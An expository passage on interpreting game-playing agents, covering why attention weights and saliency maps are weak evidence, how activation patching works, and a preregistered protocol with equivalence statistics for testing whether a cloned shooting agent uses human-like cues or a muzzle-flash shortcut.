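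Researchers can read every number in an agent's network, which they cannot do with a human player's brain. The easiest numbers to interpret seem to be the weights that attention heads give to remembered frames. If an agent fires while attending to the frame in which an enemy appeared, the enemy may be the reason it fired, but the attention weights alone do not prove this.

The arithmetic of attention explains why this does not follow. A head multiplies the content *v*<sub>i</sub> of each frame *i* by its weight α<sub>i</sub> and adds up the results:

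$$\text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

If two frames have the same content, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A high weight has no effect if later parts of the network don't use what the frame contributes. Information about a frame can also reach the action by other routes.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in language networks often had little relation to other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports many cases where even the highest weights had no large effect on the decision. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a network trained on a number theory problem. The input with the largest measured effect on the answer received almost no attention, and one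 of the two inputs with the most attention was not among the ten most influential.

Some researchers think this criticism goes too far. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a reply called "Attention is not not Explanation", which found that the substitute weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong, and report that they isolated the part of attention that causally affects the output. But identifying that part requires more than looking at the weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that researchers have to alter or remove a component to learn what it does.

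Maps of the pixels that most affect an agent's output have a similar weakness. In the *Amidar* experiment, the score display was about equally prominent on these maps whether or not changing the score ruined the agent's play. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about game agents that researchers had based on such maps, and found that only three had more direct experimental support. They recommend making each claim one that an experiment could refute, by stating what is prominent on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned from it, and what behavior should result.

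A common way to run such an experiment inside the network is activation patching:

1. Run the agent on a scene with an obstacle and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the same scene without the obstacle, where it gives braking a probability of, say, 0.02.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the values at one place in the network with those saved from the first.
4. Compare the probability of braking.

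If the probability jumps to 0.9, the values at that place can cause the agent to brake. The researcher should also patch in values from a scene with a different new object, to check that the original values carry information about obstacles and not just about change. If the first patch has no effect, the place may still matter, because another part of the network may carry the same information. Patching also mixes values from two scenes, and that mixture may never occur in normal operation.

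Patching can therefore show what an agent's action depends on, at least in the scenes tested, and roughly where in the network that dependence lies. If the agent turns out to rely on something people do not use, the claim of a shared process is refuted. Patching cannot confirm a shared process by itself, because nobody can patch a player's brain, so the evidence about people still has to come from behavior, brain measurements or both.

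### A protocol for one game agent

An agent cloned from recordings of a shooting game might fire about as often as players do and win about as many games. If the gun gives off a long-lasting flash, like the one Kanervisto and colleagues described in *Doom*, this resemblance has at least three possible explanations. The agent may fire at enemies that a player could see and have roughly a player's memory. It may have learned the shortcut of firing whenever the flash is on the screen. Or it may respond to enemies but see finer detail and remember more exactly than a player can.

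Before running any test, the researchers write down what each explanation predicts:

| Test | Human-like cues and limits | Shortcut | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy in view, no flash | Fires as often as players | Rarely fires | Fires at least as often as players |
| Flash, no enemy | Fires as rarely as players | Fires often | Rarely fires |
| Removing detail too faint for players | No change | No change | Slower or less accurate |
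| Eight enemies hidden behind two doors | About 75% right | About 50% right | Nearly 100% right |
| Error consistency with players on figures in fog | Within the range between players | Near zero | Below the range between players |
| Patching in internal values from a scene with an enemy but no flash | Firing becomes more likely | Little change | Firing becomes more likely |

No single row separates all three explanations except the memory test, and an agent could combine them, for example by using the flash only when the enemy is hard to make out. The order of work also matters:

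1. Fix the version of the agent and publish the table, the scenes' general design and the rules for deciding what counts as a match.
2. Build the scenes by changing the state of the game. Ask a small group of players whether anything looks odd, and adjust the fog until they are right about 75% of the time.
3. Recruit new players, and give them the agent's goal, picture resolution and frame rate. Show each surprising scene only to people who have not met it before.
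4. Run the agent on the same scenes, along with several copies retrained with different random numbers. The 140 versions of VPT are a warning that one copy may not represent the rest.
5. Keep some scenes secret. If the developers later train the agent on the published ones, use the secret ones for the next test.

To claim a match, researchers should show that any difference between players and agent is small enough to ignore. A statistically insignificant difference does not show this, because a small experiment can easily produce one. Suppose firing rates within 10 percentage points of each other count as equal, and players and agent both fire in about 90% of scenes. With 20 independent trials for each, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points, so even identical results would not establish a match. With 200 trials for each, the margin of error is about 6 points, and an observed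 difference of up to 4 points would still establish a match.

The players' results may also contradict the predictions in the human-like column. If players remember where eight enemies are 90% of the time, the assumption that they can track only four was wrong, perhaps because they remember enemies in groups. The researchers should then compare the agent with what the players did, and test any new explanation in the next experiment. They should also report each row separately, not as a total. An agent that passes the flash tests but fails the memory test will probably fire at the right things in an unfamiliar room, but may search that room in a way no player would.
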